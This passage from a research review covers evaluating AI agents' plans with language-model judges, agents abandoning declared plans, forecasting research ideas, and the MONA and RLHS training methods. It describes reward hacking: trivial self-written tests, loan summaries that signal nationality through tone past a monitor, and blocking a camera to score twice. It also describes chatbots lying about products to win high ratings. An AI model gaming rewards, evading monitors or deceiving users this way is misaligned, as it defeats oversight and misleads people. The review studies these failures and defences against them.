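2. It reads one plan and scores it from 0 to 5, in half-point steps, on localization (finding the right places), scope (leaving unrelated code alone) and reasoning.

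The prompt restricts the judge to the plan and excludes the final code and whether it runs. The overall score is

S = 0.5 × localization + 0.25 × scope + 0.25 × reasoning

converted to a scale of 0 to 100. Wang, Shi and colleagues used it to compare plans that DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote with and without a guide to the code, for 30 requests on each of two harnesses. A plan won if its score was at least three points higher. A half-point difference in localization is worth five points overall, so the smallest possible change in that rating is enough to decide a winner. The same difference in scope or reasoning is worth only 2.5 points, which is a tie. The results therefore depend heavily on how consistently the judges rate localization.

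Three judges scored the plans: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Together, they preferred the plan written with the guide in 38.3% of comparisons on the Codex harness and the other plan in 28.3%. On the Terminus-2 harness, the figures were 45.6% and 26.7%. All three judges favored the guide on both harnesses, which Wang, Shi and colleagues take as a sign that the result doesn't depend on any one judge. However, each judge's lead of 10 percentage points on Codex amounts to only three requests out of 30, and the judges were all reading the same plans. (DeepSeek-V4-Pro was judging its own work, but it wrote both sets of plans, so favoring itself should not have helped either set.)

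Writing the answer key first keeps the plan from influencing it, but the key can still be wrong. In a separate test, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each wrote reference plans for the requests. On Codex, the guide helped DeepSeek's plans identify 14.3 percentage points more of the reference plan's files when Opus had written the reference, and 0.4 points more when GPT-5.5 had. If two strong models disagree this much about which files to change, a person or tests probably need to check a judge's own answer key.

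### One score for the quality of a plan

*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader framework, Agent GPA (for goal, plan and action), which has a separate judge for each of several qualities, including the quality of the agent's plan. In the main test, each judge was Claude Sonnet 4 with a different prompt, and the judges scored research agents from 0 to 3.

The plan-quality judge's prompt contains the entire trajectory, including the tool outputs and the final answer, along with an instruction to ignore the execution when assessing the initial plan. The prompt describes any mention of the execution as "an immediate failure of your task". This may stop the judge from writing about the execution, but the execution may still influence its assessment.

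The instruction also makes an exception for plans that the agent changes partway through. For these, the judge has to read the preceding tool outputs and error messages to decide whether the new plan is a sensible response. This is reasonable, since the judge can't tell whether a new plan fixes a problem without knowing what the problem was. One example in the prompt is an updated plan identical to the original, even though the first two steps had already failed. But the research agents revised their plans often, so much of what the judge assessed was planning done after execution had begun. Its scores are therefore closer to those of a judge that sees the run and tries to disregard it.

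The table compares the judges' scores with human scores on 59 test runs. A judge's score matches the human score if both are the lowest, both are the highest, or both are one of the two in between. The last column is Krippendorff's alpha over five readings of the same runs. It is 1 if the judge's scores are identical every time and about 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance.

| Quality scored | Matches with humans | Correlation with humans | Consistency |
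|---|---|---|---|
| Plan quality | 69.5% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Following the plan | 86.4% | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Choice of tools | 86.8% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Use of tools | 72.5% | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Logical consistency | 88.1% | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Efficiency of execution | 35.6% | 0.62 | 0.93 |

The plan-quality judge was the least consistent of the six. Its scores for the same run typically varied by about half a point on the scale of 0 to 3. The efficiency judge had the most consistent scores but matched the humans least often, apparently because it marked agents down for faults unrelated to efficiency.

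Jia and colleagues used a program to rewrite the plan-quality prompt repeatedly, favoring versions whose scores varied less between readings. Consistency rose from 0.63 to 0.81. The new prompts had more detailed scoring rules, which may well have made the judge more accurate too, but this objective would also favor a prompt that led the judge to give almost every plan the same score.

Agreement looks better by a looser measure, with 96.6% of the plan-quality scores within one point of the human score. But a judge that gave every plan a 2 would also be within one point unless the human had given a 0. Average errors on a five-point scale can mislead in a similar way. If expert ratings are evenly spread from 1 to 5, a judge that always answers 3 without reading the plan is off by 1.2 points on average, so an average error of 0.9 would be only a quarter lower. If half of the expert ratings were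 3 and the rest were 2 or 4, always answering 3 would give an average error of only 0.5, and a judge with an average error of 0.9 would do worse than that.

Jia and colleagues also tested whether the judges could find particular faults. Human annotators had marked 281 errors in the test runs, 14 of them plan faults. The plan-quality judge caught 10 of the 14, but only 37% of the errors it flagged were plan faults, which implies that it also flagged 17 other errors. Its accuracy was 92.5%, while a judge that flagged nothing would have scored 95.0% because plan faults were rare.

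Jia and colleagues suggest that the annotators overlooked some real faults and that the judge's precision is therefore better than it looks. However, the published accuracy can be reproduced only if all 17 supposed false alarms were among the 281 errors the annotators had marked. In that case, they were real errors that the annotators had put in a different category, such as choosing the wrong tool. Some could have been visible in the plan, while others may have come from the later steps that the judge was supposed to ignore. Giving the same judge only the task, the list of tools and the initial plan would show how much the later steps matter.

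### Plans that depend on guesses

A plan can be sensible even if it rests on an assumption that turns out to be false. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *From Assumptions to Actions*, deal with this problem in simulated households, where two agents search for objects and neither can see the whole house. A language model works out what an agent might assume, links each set of assumptions to an action, and scores the combination before the agent acts:

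U = L × G − λC

L is the estimated probability that the assumptions are true, G is how much the action would help if they are, C is the cost of moving or sending a message, and λ is the weight given to cost. In one case, an agent looking for a loaf of bread initially planned to search the bedroom again, though it had not yet been to the kitchen. The evaluator gave the bread a very low probability of being in the bedroom and a high probability of being in the kitchen, so the agent went there instead.

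As an invented example, suppose finding the bread has a gain of 0.9, reaching either room has a cost of 0.1, and λ is 1. If the probabilities are 0.05 for the bedroom and 0.6 for the kitchen, the scores are −0.055 and 0.44. The kitchen is the better choice even if the bread turns out to be elsewhere. Because the judge gives separate estimates, a developer can check whether assumptions rated at 60% come true about 60% of the time, which a single rating of the plan would not allow.

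Seo and colleagues score one action at a time, together with the assumptions behind it, so their method doesn't show how well a judge would assess a long plan, where small errors can compound. If a plan depends on five independent assumptions that each have an 80% chance of holding, a judge that puts each at 90% will estimate the chance that all five hold at 59% instead of 33%.

### Which plans judges assess well

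The best evidence for language-model judges comes from plans with requirements that can be listed in advance, such as a measure that a study has to define. GPT-5 was about as accurate as a human annotator at checking these requirements. The weaker agreement on Agent GPA's plan-quality score suggests that judges are less reliable when they have to decide what a good plan would contain, although the two results also come from different models and tasks.

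A judge also needs a written plan. Jia and colleagues could not use their plan-quality judge on a coding agent or a data-analysis agent because neither agent's record contained an explicit plan. A developer could require agents to write a plan, but an agent might not follow the plan it wrote.

Safety is the largest gap in this evidence. Huang and colleagues' questions cover the ethics of a research plan, including whether it addresses how others might misuse the results, but a plan can discuss misuse and still contain a harmful step. A proper test would pair safe plans with versions in which one step is harmful, such as deleting files without a backup, and measure how many harmful plans the judge approves and how many safe ones it rejects.

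## Whether plan scores predict what happens after execution

A judge can agree with experts about a plan and still fail to predict how the run will end. The agent may abandon the plan after a few steps, it may follow a good plan and have bad luck, or the judge and the experts may both have misjudged the plan. A developer needs to know which of these happened, because replacing the judge won't help if agents are ignoring their plans. Studies of AI agents and of research ideas have mostly found weak links between scores given before execution and the eventual results, often with more than one possible explanation.

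### Plans that agents declare and then drop

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested three models on four benchmarks: the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld, the bug fixes of SWE-bench Verified, and two sets of web tasks, Mind2Web and WebArena. Before acting, the agent declared one of four planning modes:

- **Predefined:** write a complete list of steps and never change it.
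- **Sequential:** take one step at a time and revise the rest of the plan as results come in.
- **Hierarchical:** split the task into subgoals, then split those into smaller tasks.
- **Search:** write several competing plans, try each from a fresh start and keep the best run.

In the first experiment, the agent wrote a plan in its chosen mode. The plan then went into the prompt of an ordinary agent that picks one action at a time. A program checked whether the run contained every step of the plan in the declared order, with extra actions allowed in between. The table shows the share of runs that passed.

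| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

Oota and colleagues report a range of 22% to 45% for three benchmarks in their abstract, which fits the first three rows except for Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench. Agents departed from long plans more often than from short ones. On ALFWorld, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven. Oota and colleagues attribute the higher figures on WebArena to short plans, but plans there average 5.1 to 6.7 steps in their table, slightly more than on SWE-bench.

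These figures probably overstate the problem. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek chose Sequential mode for at least 107 of the 134 tasks. A Sequential plan is supposed to change as the agent learns more, but the program failed any run that skipped an original step. Whether an agent has followed a plan is also hard to judge. Two people who read 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed on 71% of them, for a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.35. The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other.

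### What enforcing the plan achieved

In the second experiment, Oota and colleagues replaced the ordinary agent with separate software for each mode that controls how the model works through its plan. The table shows DeepSeek's results on ALFWorld and the average score a judge gave the plans.

| Method | Success rate | Plan score (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 0.44 | – |
| Plan in the prompt | 0.48 | 2.84 |
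| Predefined software | 0.56 | 2.75 |
| Sequential software | 0.63 | 2.84 |
| Hierarchical software | 0.84 | 2.72 |
| Search software | 0.92 | 2.53 |
| Software for the declared mode | 0.72 | – |

The headline result, a rise in success from 0.48 to 0.92, comes from using Search for every task, whatever mode the model had declared. When the software matched the declared mode, success rose only to 0.72.

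Search also tries an average of 3.3 plans per task on ALFWorld before a judge picks a run, and these extra attempts could explain the gain. To test this, Oota and colleagues ran the agent three times without a plan and had the same judge choose among the runs. Success reached 0.53, and even a perfect choice among the three would have reached only 0.60, so extra attempts account for a small part of the gain.

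It is less clear that the rest came from following the plan. The software supplies the steps in order, but the prompts for Predefined, Hierarchical and Search mode describe the plan as a hint and tell the model to ignore it when the situation requires something else. Predefined mode, which never changes the list of steps, improved success the least. The larger gains may come from breaking up the work or starting again with a different guess about where an object is.

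The benefits were smaller on other benchmarks. DeepSeek's success on SWE-bench rose from 0.36 with the plan in the prompt to 0.44 in Hierarchical mode. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek solved 5.7% of tasks in its best mode, compared with 3.8% with the plan in the prompt and 5.8% with no plan.

### Plan scores and success

Oota and colleagues had Gemma score plans that DeepSeek and Qwen wrote for ALFWorld tasks on coverage of the goal, choice of tools, order of steps and efficiency. They told Gemma to assess whether each plan was a good strategy at the time the agent wrote it, and said it "must not use or reference execution information."

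The published prompt leaves it unclear whether the judge could still see the execution. Its heading describes the execution as "withheld" and the input as the goal and initial plan only. But the instructions tell the judge to look for the first section labeled as a plan, to use the agent's initial thinking if there isn't one, and not to infer missing steps from the execution trace. A judge that received only the goal and the plan would not need these instructions. They would make sense for a judge that read the entire trajectory, as Jia and colleagues' judge did, and this judge's scoring scheme is modeled on theirs.

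If the outcomes had leaked to the judge, plan scores would probably have correlated with success, but they barely did. Oota and colleagues report 20 correlations between plan score and success, covering two models, five methods and two sets of runs. The correlations range from −0.06 to 0.18 and average 0.03. With 134 tasks in a set, chance alone would usually produce a correlation between −0.17 and 0.17.

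The link is weak partly because the judge gave most plans full marks. Scores are whole numbers up to 3, so an average of 2.84 means that at least 84% of the plans scored 3. Even if the other 16% all scored 2 and all failed, the correlation would be only 0.42 with 48% of tasks solved. Qwen's Search plans had the lowest average score, 1.94, which left more room for variation, and two of the highest correlations, 0.16 and 0.18.

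The table shows more clearly that execution matters. DeepSeek's plans succeeded at a rate of 0.48 when they went into the prompt and 0.63 when the Sequential software ran them, although they scored 2.84 in both cases. A score for the plan alone could not have predicted that difference.

### Research ideas before and after the work

Human experts also have difficulty predicting results from a proposal. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to each carry out one idea for a new way of prompting language models. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other 24. Each researcher received a random idea from their preferred topics and was not told who wrote it. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper about the results.

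Experts had scored the ideas in an earlier study, before there were any results. A new group of 58 experts then reviewed the finished papers and code. The table shows the average scores out of 10.

| Quality | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
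| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores fell significantly more for AI ideas than for human ideas on all four qualities. AI ideas had a clear lead at first but ended up scoring slightly lower than human ideas, though with 43 projects the final difference could be due to chance.

The early scores also did little to identify the better ideas within each group. For effectiveness, the correlation between early and late scores was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ones. But 24 ideas are too few to measure a correlation well. The 95% interval around 0.17 runs from about −0.25 to 0.54, so the early scores could be useless or fairly informative.

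Departures from the original ideas explain little of the drop. The researchers made about three changes per idea, all to details of the experiments such as datasets and metrics. Reviewers gave both groups about 6.4 out of 10 for faithfulness to the original ideas. In six AI projects, the researchers used an automatic evaluation instead of the proposed study with human raters, but removing those projects did not change the conclusions. Luck is also a poor explanation for the larger drop for AI ideas, since random assignment made bad luck equally likely in both groups. Luck could still have weakened the correlations within each group, because only one researcher carried out each idea.

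Misjudgment most likely explains the gap between the groups. Early reviewers often scored a method on the assumption that it would work, and they rarely discussed experimental design. One AI idea relied on a dataset that did not exist, and others required expensive panels of experts or native speakers. A judge could in principle catch such faults before any work begins.

The scores given after execution are not a perfect standard either. The average novelty score of AI ideas fell by more than a point, although an idea's novelty does not depend on how well it works. The full papers may have helped reviewers recognize similar earlier work. Disappointing results may also have lowered their opinion of everything else, which would be outcome bias.

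### Choosing the better of two ideas

Predictions seem to work better when the question is narrower. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) had language models predict which of two ideas for the same goal, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, would do better on most of a set of benchmarks. They took the ideas and results from published papers and used at least three benchmarks per pair, which makes a lucky win less likely than with a single test.

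The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers for relevant findings. This system picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. On a harder set of 45 pairs about language processing, it was right 64.4% of the time, versus 48.9% for the majority vote of five experts, a difference of seven pairs. The 95% interval for the system's accuracy extends down to about 50%. The best expert on each topic, chosen after the results were known, scored 60%.

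Wen and colleagues also report that models without this training did no better than guessing. But they asked each model twice, swapping the order of the ideas, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25% under that rule, so GPT-4.1, at 51.9%, may have done better than guessing.

Researchers seldom publish a new method that loses to an old one, so a system comparing published ideas could do well by picking the newer one. Wen and colleagues found that the system they tested was about equally accurate whether or not the newer idea had won. On unpublished projects, it was right 63.6% of the time, though that test drew on only 35 ideas.

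*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes a similar approach, using results from public leaderboards. Its smaller fine-tuned models matched or beat frontier models, but the evidence again covers only language processing, and the paper does not show how much such forecasts help in choosing which ideas to pursue. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the kinds of ideas that models and people produce, but not how those ideas turn out.

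### How an accurate score can have a weak link

A correct assessment of a plan may only weakly predict whether a single run succeeds, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of all plans are good. An agent that follows a good plan succeeds 70% of the time, and one that follows a bad plan succeeds 40% of the time. An agent that drops its plan succeeds 55% of the time, whether the plan was good or bad. The table shows the correlation between the judge's verdict on the plan and the success of the run.

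| Judge | Agent always follows the plan | Agent follows one plan in four |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Right 80% of the time | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Guessing | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Luck limits even the perfect judge's correlation with outcomes to 0.30. If the agent follows only a quarter of its plans, roughly the rate that Oota and colleagues measured on ALFWorld, that correlation drops to 0.08, and 134 tasks are too few to reliably distinguish it from zero. For the judge that is right 80% of the time, reliably distinguishing the correlation from zero would take nearly 4,000 runs. The correlations near zero on ALFWorld are therefore compatible with a good judge, a bad judge, or one that gives almost every plan the same score.

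A weak link between plan scores and outcomes matters to a developer who wants to forecast success. That developer may do better to wait until the agent has started work, since scoring the first four actions of a run improved Yan and colleagues' predictions. But a developer who wants to reward good planning should not reject an accurate plan score just because agents ignore the plans or have bad luck.

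A strong correlation between plan scores and outcomes would not prove that the scores measure plan quality, because they might only reflect how easy each task is. Comparing different plans for the same task avoids this problem.

### Data that would separate the explanations

| Possible reason for a weak link | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge misjudged the plan | Carry out high-scoring and low-scoring plans for the same task many times | Both succeed equally often |
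| The agent did not follow the plan | Run the same plans with and without software that enforces every step | The score predicts success only with enforcement |
| The result was luck | Run each plan many times from the same starting point | The score predicts the plan's success rate much better than it predicts one result |

Oota and colleagues' repeated runs give a rough estimate of how much results vary between attempts at the same task. In Hierarchical mode, Gemma solved 60.0% of ALFWorld tasks in one attempt and 75.4% in at least one of two. For a task with success rate p, the expected gain from a second attempt is p(1 − p), which is also the variance of a single result on that task. The average gain of 0.154 therefore estimates the variance within tasks. The total variance is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, so about 64% of it comes from differences between attempts at the same task. For DeepSeek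 in the same mode on SWE-bench, the share is about 25%.

Those percentages may reflect differences in plan quality as well as luck, because the software has the model write a new plan on each attempt. To isolate luck, a researcher would have to run the same plan repeatedly. In the invented example, if the agent always followed the plan, averaging the results of ten runs per plan would raise the correlation from 0.30 to 0.71 for the perfect judge and from 0.18 to 0.42 for the judge with 80% accuracy.

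Testing the second explanation only on runs in which the agent followed its plan would bias the result. Agents often drop a plan because it isn't working, so the plans they keep are likely to be better than average or to belong to easier tasks. Assigning plans at random and using software that enforces each step would avoid this bias. Oota and colleagues' software instead lets the model treat a step as a hint.

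Another approach is to give the agent a plan that people have already checked. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) did this in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, as part of a study of 104 tasks on live websites. They assessed planning, execution and replanning separately, and concluded that the main bottleneck was execution, meaning the clicks and other actions needed to complete each step. GPT-5-nano's plans in ordinary English left out only 4.2% of the steps in the human plans, although they often included unnecessary ones.

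Aghzal and colleagues also found that letting the agent revise its plan once, after exploring the site, substantially improved success. Yet the share of human steps with an exact match in the agent's plan fell from 60.6% to 56.1%. A judge that scored plans by their similarity to the human ones would have given the revised plans lower scores, even though the revisions helped. The revised plans may have left out steps the agent had already completed, or they may have suited the website better than the human plans did.

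## Training on foresight and training on simulated consequences

A judge's score for a plan or a step can be a useful training reward even if it barely predicts how a single run will end. The developer must decide whether the judge gives that score before or after learning what the plan or step led to. Two papers from January 2025 give opposite advice. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) warns that rewarding results can teach an agent strategies that nobody understands well enough to check, while *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) warns that ratings given before anyone knows the results can teach a chatbot to please people with false claims. Both teams used small models or toy environments, so their experiments are better evidence of how each kind of reward can fail than of how often it would.

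### Rewarding one step at a time

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for everything that follows it. At step i, it trains the agent to choose the action with the highest expected value of

r_i + γ · r_(i+1) + γ² · r_(i+2) + …

where r_i is the reward at step i and γ, which is at most 1, determines how much later rewards count. MONA drops the later rewards and adds a rating from an overseer:

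r_i + A_i

The overseer can be a person or a model. It estimates how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, without seeing what happens next, and this estimate is its approval, A_i. To train the agent, the developer records a run, cuts it into single steps, attaches the approval for each step and treats each step as a complete run. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but mainly in ways that make sense to the overseer.

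The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two coordinated steps. In Farquhar and colleagues' first environment, an agent built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a small programming problem. It then writes code and earns a reward for the share of those tests the code passes. A judge, also Gemini 1.5 Flash, scores the tests before the code exists. It considers only whether each test is valid and correct, so ten copies of one trivial test can earn full marks.

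As an illustration, suppose the agent's code would pass all of the trivial tests but only 70% of a varied set. The test score has a tenth of the weight of the code score. Ignoring some small penalties, the test-writing step earns the following credit:

| Tests | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of a trivial test | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Ten varied tests | 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 | 0.1 |

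Ordinary training favors the trivial tests by 0.3. Under MONA they have no such advantage, because the reward for passing the tests counts only toward the step of writing the code. (A weaker incentive to write easy tests remains, since they are less likely to contain mistakes.)

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times for a sorting problem, each with a list that was already in order. Its code returned the list unchanged, while the MONA agent's code sorted it. Farquhar and colleagues report that the MONA agent had a lower measured reward but did better on high-quality tests not used in training. They ran each method ten times and published these results only as graphs. To leave room for improvement, they had told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, and they believe this affected what it learned.

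The judge of the tests didn't see the outcome for either agent, and it gave both the same scores for the same work. Hiding the outcome therefore wasn't enough to prevent the exploit. Ordinary training still passed the reward for the outcome back to the test-writing step, where it outweighed the scores of a judge that didn't penalize trivial tests.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove more generally that when an ordinary agent acts, it has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present state, reward and approval. But a MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about a single step. It can also happen to carry out the first half of an exploit if that half scores well by itself.

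One-step exploits are a real problem. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes training in which a reward model scores one reply at a time. Those scores kept rising, while performance on a separate evaluation improved at first and then declined. The trained model had learned habits that the reward model scored too highly, such as asking several questions in one reply.

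### Loan decisions and a blocked camera

In the second environment, the agent summarizes a loan application, then accepts or rejects it after reading only its own summary. Farquhar and colleagues generated the data so that the rewarded decision always matched the applicant's nationality (accept if Welsh, reject if English) but matched their finances only 70% of the time. The rewarded decision earns 1 and the other earns −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalizes summaries that mention or hint at nationality.

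The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher because it had learned to convey nationality through tone, even though the monitor almost never objected to its summaries. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the ordinary agent described the debt-to-income ratio as very low. For an English applicant with the same figures, it wrote that the extremely low margin needed careful consideration. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

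The monitor seems to have mattered little. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinary agent still hid nationality in the tone. MONA's advantage in this environment probably came from cutting the link between the two steps rather than from the quality of the approval.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole. Pushing a box into the hole earns one point, and each move loses 0.01. A camera pointed at the hole ends the run when it detects a box going in, so the agent is supposed to score only once. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from how well an ideal agent, which pushes in only one box, would do from each position. Blocking the camera earns no immediate points and is a detour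 for the ideal agent, so it scores worse than heading for the hole.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the rates below from data that Farquhar and colleagues released. Heath also trained agents using approval from a program that had learned from examples, and the last row shows the best of these agents.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one box | Neither |
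|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% | about 88% |

The first two rows confirm the original analysis but are not an independent replication. They also make MONA look better than it should, because the ideal approval already contained the intended behavior. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent performed the task less consistently. Letting it plan over several steps restored its performance, but planning too far ahead brought the exploit back.

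The learned approval is closer to what a developer would have in practice. Heath took one classifier's estimate of how likely a move was to belong to an intended run and subtracted another's estimate of how likely it was to belong to an exploit. The resulting agent never blocked the camera to score twice, but as Heath acknowledges, an agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to cheat. Its average return was −0.363, not far from the −0.5 an agent would get for wandering until the 50-step limit. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. With longer training, the agent might learn to complete the task as intended, or it might learn to cheat.

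Heath's approach also needs labeled examples of the exploit. A developer who trains the approval model this way loses one of MONA's main advantages, which is that nobody has to detect the exploit in advance.

### The performance that MONA gives up

MONA earned less measured reward than ordinary training in all three environments, but the extra reward from ordinary training came from cheating. These environments therefore can't measure a more important drawback of MONA, the loss of good strategies that the overseer doesn't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. It looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated it poorly, so a MONA agent would have been unlikely to learn it.

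How much performance the MONA agent loses depends on the overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward an expert would obtain after the action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives some idea of what happens when step rewards lack foresight. Models rewarded for immediate progress behaved much like a planner that looks only one step ahead, whereas those rewarded for the final outcome came closest to optimal planning. A third reward, which scored each step without changing which overall strategy was best, also kept behavior close to optimal. An agent can therefore be scored on individual steps without becoming short-sighted, as long as the scores account for the future.

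Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of early 2025. They thought people could still detect and fix most reward hacking, and recommended better monitoring first. They proposed MONA for later systems whose strategies people might not be able to follow.

### Approval that depends on results

A developer might try to improve the overseer's foresight by showing it what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan environment. An untrained copy of the model read the agent's summary and made a decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent still trained on one step at a time, but it again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the untrained copy responded to the tone without being told to.

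Suppose a reader given a neutral summary matches the rewarded decision 70% of the time, for an average reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A slanted summary raises the match rate to 90%, for an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Approval based on the result then favors the slanted summary by 0.4, while a monitor that notices nothing wrong with either summary gives both the same score. The outcome is worse than useless as feedback here because it rewards slanting, and the agent can exploit it without planning ahead.

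Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, from what they expect to be the safest to the least safe:

1. The overseer predicts whether the action would help if the overseer finished the task.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does.
3. The overseer relies on a better predictor, such as a prediction market.
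4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator and rates the action by the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer rates the action by the result.
6. The agent finishes the task for real, which makes MONA equivalent to ordinary training.

Their main experiments used the second method, and they count the failure with the untrained copy as an example of the fourth. They haven't tested all the methods. The third method illustrates why better prediction isn't always safer. Traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the forecast was high.

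### Ratings after simulated consequences

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare conversations and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The raters usually give their opinion before acting on the advice. Liang and colleagues argue that this rewards a chatbot for raising people's expectations, whether or not the advice is any good. They express the difference as follows:

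foresight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from the person's beliefs b(z)

hindsight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from a world model

Here s is the state of the world, such as whether a television has a certain feature, and z is the person's state of mind after the conversation. U is how well things should turn out for someone in that state of mind in that world. In both formulas, the conversation influences what the person decides to do. In the first, it also influences the person's beliefs about the television, so a false claim can raise the rating directly. In the second, a developer can prevent this by keeping the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

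RLHS, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, works like this:

1. A simulated customer, played by a language model, asks the chatbot for advice.
2. The customer decides what to buy, if anything.
3. A world model simulates the result, such as whether the product meets the customer's requirement.
4. The customer compares two such experiences and states a preference.
5. The developer trains the chatbot on these preferences.

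The chatbots were Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer and served as the world model. The chatbots advised on products, restaurants and online courses, with three options to choose from each time. The chatbot could see all the details of the options, but the customer had to ask for them. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for each kind of advice.

A utility score measured the result. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that fails the requirement scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Options A and C both had 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438, respectively. Option B cost $1,010, but its resolution was unspecified. Choosing C scores 1, choosing A scores 1,438/1,860 ≈ 0.77, and choosing B scores −1 if it turns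 out not to have 8K. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that B had 8K, and the customer chose it. The chatbot trained with simulated consequences recommended C.

The table shows results for Llama 2 7B on shopping advice, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. PPO generates new conversations during training, while DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons.

| Training | Satisfaction | Utility |
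|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, simulated consequences | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, consequences simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, simulated consequences | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that failed their requirement, yet they gave the chatbot almost perfect satisfaction ratings. Training on simulated consequences raised average utility to modestly above that of buying nothing. Even the small model's less accurate simulations produced most of the improvement.

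### Two hundred human shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with a chatbot based on Llama 3 8B. Each person took part in one of ten scenarios, rated the chatbot, learned whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers could also return the product, and a return counted as regret.

| Chatbot trained on | First rating (1 to 5) | Second rating | Utility | Regret |
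|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated consequences | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were nearly the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the more honest one. After people learned the results, the ratings differed by more than a point.

The evidence is somewhat weaker than the number of participants suggests. The chatbots' answers were written in advance, so people in the same scenario reacted to much the same text, and there were only ten scenarios. However, Liang and colleagues report that the chatbot trained with simulated consequences did consistently better across them.

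They also checked whether the simulated customer was a fair substitute for people. Its preference matched that of the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios, but a sample that small is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 69%.

Liang and colleagues don't report testing a judge that had the product details but not the outcome. Their evaluators who gave immediate ratings had neither, so the improvement may come largely from better information about the products rather than from hindsight. A judge with the product details could have caught the false claim about 8K before anyone bought a television, just as Kumar and colleagues' judges caught more errors when they had the source material. Hindsight would be harder to replace where nobody has the relevant facts in advance, for example when the question is whether a course will help someone find a job.

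### How both warnings can be right

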